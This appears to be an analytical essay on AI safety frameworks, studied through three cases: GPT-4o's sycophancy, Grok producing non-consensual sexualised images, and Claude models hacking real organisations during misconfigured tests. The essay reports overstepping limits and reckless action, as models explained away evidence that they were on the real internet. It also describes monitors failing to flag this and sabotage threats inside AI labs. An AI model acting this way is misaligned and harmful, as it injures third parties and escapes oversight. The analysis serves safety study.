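Small trials are almost useless for detecting an increase in this kind of harm because it is so rare. The table shows how many people a company would need in each of two groups, one with the old model and one with the new, to have an 80% chance of noticing an increase from 0.15%. It uses the conventional 5% standard for statistical significance and assumes a perfect detector.

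| Share of users affected after the update | Extra people affected each week among 800 million | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 80,000 | About 2.4 million |
| 0.20% | 400,000 | About 110,000 |
| 0.30% | 1.2 million | About 16,000 |

A careful trial with 5,000 people in each group would therefore have only about a 35% chance of detecting that an update had doubled the rate. The trial would also have to last long enough for attachment to develop. Companies can improve their chances of catching such an update by testing a model on difficult conversations chosen to provoke bad replies, as OpenAI does. These tests measure the model's replies precisely but give only indirect evidence about the effect on users.

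Whether emotional reliance could meet the severity bar depends partly on whether a company adds up harms from separate incidents. If the model caused grave harm to one in every 1,000 of those 1.2 million people, that would be 1,200 people, close to OpenAI's bar of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Nobody has measured the share, and many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT. California's law counts only single incidents. OpenAI's 2025 definition does not specify whether the thousands must be hurt in one event.

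### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. The women had often posted the original pictures themselves, and Grok published the edited versions as replies on X. xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

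The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Reporters at The New York Times estimated more conservatively that it had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, out of about 4.4 million images in total. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and use different definitions. Neither shows how many of the people pictured had consented, because that cannot be determined from an image alone. Even the lower estimate works out to about 140 images a minute, far more than a team of moderators could review by hand.

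The ability was not new. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2024 that openly available models already added substantially to the risk of intimate images made without consent. The change was in how easy the images were to make and where they appeared. A user no longer had to find a special program and upload a picture to it, because the photograph, the editing tool and an audience that might include the victim's friends were all on the same network.

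Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without consent as an exception to their rule, then corrected themselves, because a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture has agreed. To refuse all such images, it has to refuse every intimate image. They consider this a worthwhile trade, which many developers make, whereas refusing to write any email would make a model nearly useless. A developer could therefore have prevented much of the harm at the model level.

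xAI could also have used information that the model lacked. It owned X, so it had access to records of who had posted a photograph and who was asking for the edit. It could have let people edit only their own pictures. In this case the model's ignorance of its context was not a good excuse, since the same company controlled both.

The episode fell short of OpenAI's severity threshold, which a million humiliating images would not meet unless "grave injury" includes psychological harm. The generic categories would also have missed it. A person requested every image, so autonomy was irrelevant, as was any skill in AI research. A threshold on general ability low enough to include this image editor would also have included ordinary ones.

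### Break-ins during misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, during tests of hacking ability, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to real systems, affecting three organisations in all.

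The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. Anthropic had also switched off the filters and monitoring it uses in its products to measure what the models could do without them.

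Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from one company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it before the site removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. The harm was serious for the organisations involved but far below the severity bar.

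The models needed no great hacking skill for these break-ins, since they relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, but they did need persistence. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, according to a later assessment by Anthropic. A test of autonomy would have measured that persistence, and Anthropic's models had probably passed its two-to-eight-hour checkpoint during 2025. Generic and specific measures could therefore both have shown in advance that the models were capable of such break-ins, but neither could have shown that someone had left the network open.

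The tests also lacked filters that Anthropic applies to a released model. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three break-ins, so a customer using that product would have been less likely to cause this harm than Anthropic's own testers were. Safety frameworks tend to treat testing as a stage before deployment, but a model running unsupervised for a day with a route to the internet is in effect already deployed.

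Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure to align the models with its intentions, but it changed its view in September. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reported on a further break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that had happened in January and gone unnoticed until August. When it disclosed this break-in, Anthropic also identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet, and the other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

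The evidence for this is fairly strong for Mythos 5, whose written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Researchers reran the model from points within the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

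More context is therefore not always enough to make a model safe. Narayanan and Kapoor worried that a model would lack the information to make the right decision. These models had hours of evidence that a statement from their developer was false, but in most cases they acted on the statement or found another reason to continue.

In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these results may not carry over to real settings. If they do, a model's tendency to cause harm can fall between versions, which a threshold tied to ability would not reflect. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks did not reveal how serious the problem was. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no legitimate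 solution.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic thinks its own incidents would not have happened on an isolated network. The harm required a capable model, a reckless disposition and an open connection, and developers' thresholds measured only capability.

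### Attempts to build context into the rules

One threshold in Anthropic's April 2026 policy depends mostly on how people use a model. It covers a danger the policy calls "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". A system meets the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, it has a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. For now, Anthropic thinks this applies mainly to AI systems used widely inside AI companies, where they could interfere with how their successors are trained or with the evidence about their own safety.

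A model can cross this threshold without any change to its abilities. Suppose a company lets a model suggest changes to its code, which an engineer must approve. Six months later the engineers are busy and let the model approve most changes itself. Every capability test would give the same result as before, but the model now has far more opportunity to do damage. A developer can notice this only by tracking how its staff use the model.

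Anthropic has not defined how much reliance counts as heavy or how much access counts as extensive. At this threshold, it commits itself to publishing an account of its systems, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that the industry as a whole go further and make a convincing argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. That argument would probably draw on restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence about the models' tendencies.

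Outsiders have had limited means of checking Anthropic's account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight because they relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers expect better terms in future. Reviewers who rely only on the company's report can assess its reasoning, but not whether staff use the models as the report describes.

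The sabotage threshold would not have flagged any of the three cases. Neither GPT-4o nor Grok posed a threat of the kind of sabotage Anthropic describes. The models in the July incidents came closer, but they ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. The access that mattered was to other people's systems, and nobody at Anthropic knew the models had it. A threshold based on access works only if the developer has an accurate list of the systems its models can reach.

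OpenAI took a different approach in its 2025 framework, which calls for a new assessment when deployment conditions change significantly, such as when OpenAI lets customers retrain a model, releases its weights or adds important new features. This rule is sensible for the dangers OpenAI tracks, because a model that is safe behind a filter may be dangerous once anyone can remove the filter.

However, the rule applies only if the change gives the model a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. A change in context therefore leads OpenAI to measure biology, hacking and AI research again. For example, a feature like ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations might prompt a reassessment. OpenAI found that this memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but none of the tracked categories would have picked up the effect. Gradual growth is also easy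 to miss. ChatGPT went from 500 million weekly users to over 800 million in about six months, with no obvious day when its deployment conditions changed.

OpenAI pays more attention to context when it chooses safeguards. Staff have to identify the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, and they can count measures such as limiting access to trusted users or restricting what the system can do as safeguards. But this happens only after a model reaches a threshold in a tracked category, so a context that is dangerous for any other reason does not get the same scrutiny.

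The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), a voluntary guide that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is broader. Its list of sources of systemic risk covers propensities (how a model tends to behave) and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) as well as capabilities. The conditions it names include access to tools, the level of human oversight, how the developer releases the model and the number of users.

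The list covers every factor that mattered in the three cases, so an assessor who worked through it honestly might have asked about each one before anything went wrong. Sycophancy and recklessness are propensities, and the number of people using ChatGPT, the connection between Grok and X, and the unmonitored network in Anthropic's tests are conditions of deployment.

The Code still starts from capability. The AI Act defines a systemic risk first as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and only then by its reach and its effects on health, safety and rights. Flattery and image editing do not obviously depend on such capabilities, so a developer could argue that the Code covers neither harm. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.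 Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour, which does not describe a chatbot that merely agrees too readily. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but they largely decide for themselves what counts as one.

A list of factors also doesn't show how much each should count. Two developers could consider the same number of users and the same level of oversight and reach opposite conclusions. A capability threshold at least commits a developer to act on a particular result, although Anthropic's experience with AI research automation suggests that even this commitment can be vague. A developer could combine the two approaches by attaching specific responses to facts about deployment that are easy to check. For example, it might require a new review whenever the number of users doubles or a model gains permission to act without a person's approval.

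A rule like this would not have helped in the July incidents, because it depends on someone reporting the change. The most useful measure would have been a simple check before starting, in which a tester tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

### Leaving these harms to product policy, law and monitoring

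A supporter of narrow frameworks can reply that these harms are not the frameworks' job, because companies have product teams and countries have courts and regulators, which deal with thousands of harms that fall short of a catastrophe. Specialists in biological weapons would probably do both jobs badly if they also had to review how a chatbot talks to its users. Anthropic explicitly leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the company's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers three threats (misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons) and that the company does not claim the report is exhaustive.

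Events in 2025 and 2026 partly support this reply. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within two days of finishing the rollout and reversed the update soon afterwards, although no framework required it to. xAI restricted Grok without anyone declaring that a capability threshold had been crossed. In all three cases the harm was less severe than the harms that frameworks exist to prevent.

Product policy as it stood in April 2025 is harder to defend. The people deciding whether to launch the GPT-4o update had favourable user ratings, doubts from a few testers, and no rule that a problem with the model's behaviour could block a launch. OpenAI has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is hard to quantify. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models without making reliance a tracked category. A company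 can therefore protect people from a harm that its safety framework does not mention, provided that someone tests for the harm before release and has the authority to stop the launch.

Legal remedies usually come only after the harm is done. Courts in California have combined lawsuits about ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*. Such cases can compensate people and make companies more careful, but they depend on evidence that the company holds, since outsiders cannot see how often a model encouraged people in distress. Laws against particular acts work better when the harm is easy to define. Courts can enforce a ban on making intimate images without consent, but a ban on chatbots agreeing too much with users would be very difficult to draft.

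Narayanan and Kapoor prefer monitoring to refusals because it can use context that a model lacks. But it works only for models that a company hosts, because nobody can monitor a model that people run on their own computers. It comes too late for harms that people cannot undo, such as an image that has already spread. It also depends on someone knowing what to look for. Anthropic missed its fourth incident in a review set up to find such events, because the search left out some transcripts. When it later tried monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled them too.

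Victims cannot be relied on to raise the alarm either. Of the three organisations in the July disclosure, the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. If another company's accident had not prompted Anthropic to look for them, the intrusions might never have been discovered.

The reply is right about where most of these harms belong, provided that somebody is responsible for each of them. It is much less convincing for sabotage inside an AI company, where a change in access could make a tolerable model catastrophically dangerous. Product policy covers customers rather than internal use, few laws apply to what a company does with its own unreleased models, and the monitoring may itself depend on AI. Internal sabotage is the only case where Anthropic has made usage part of a threshold, and it is probably where such a threshold is most needed.
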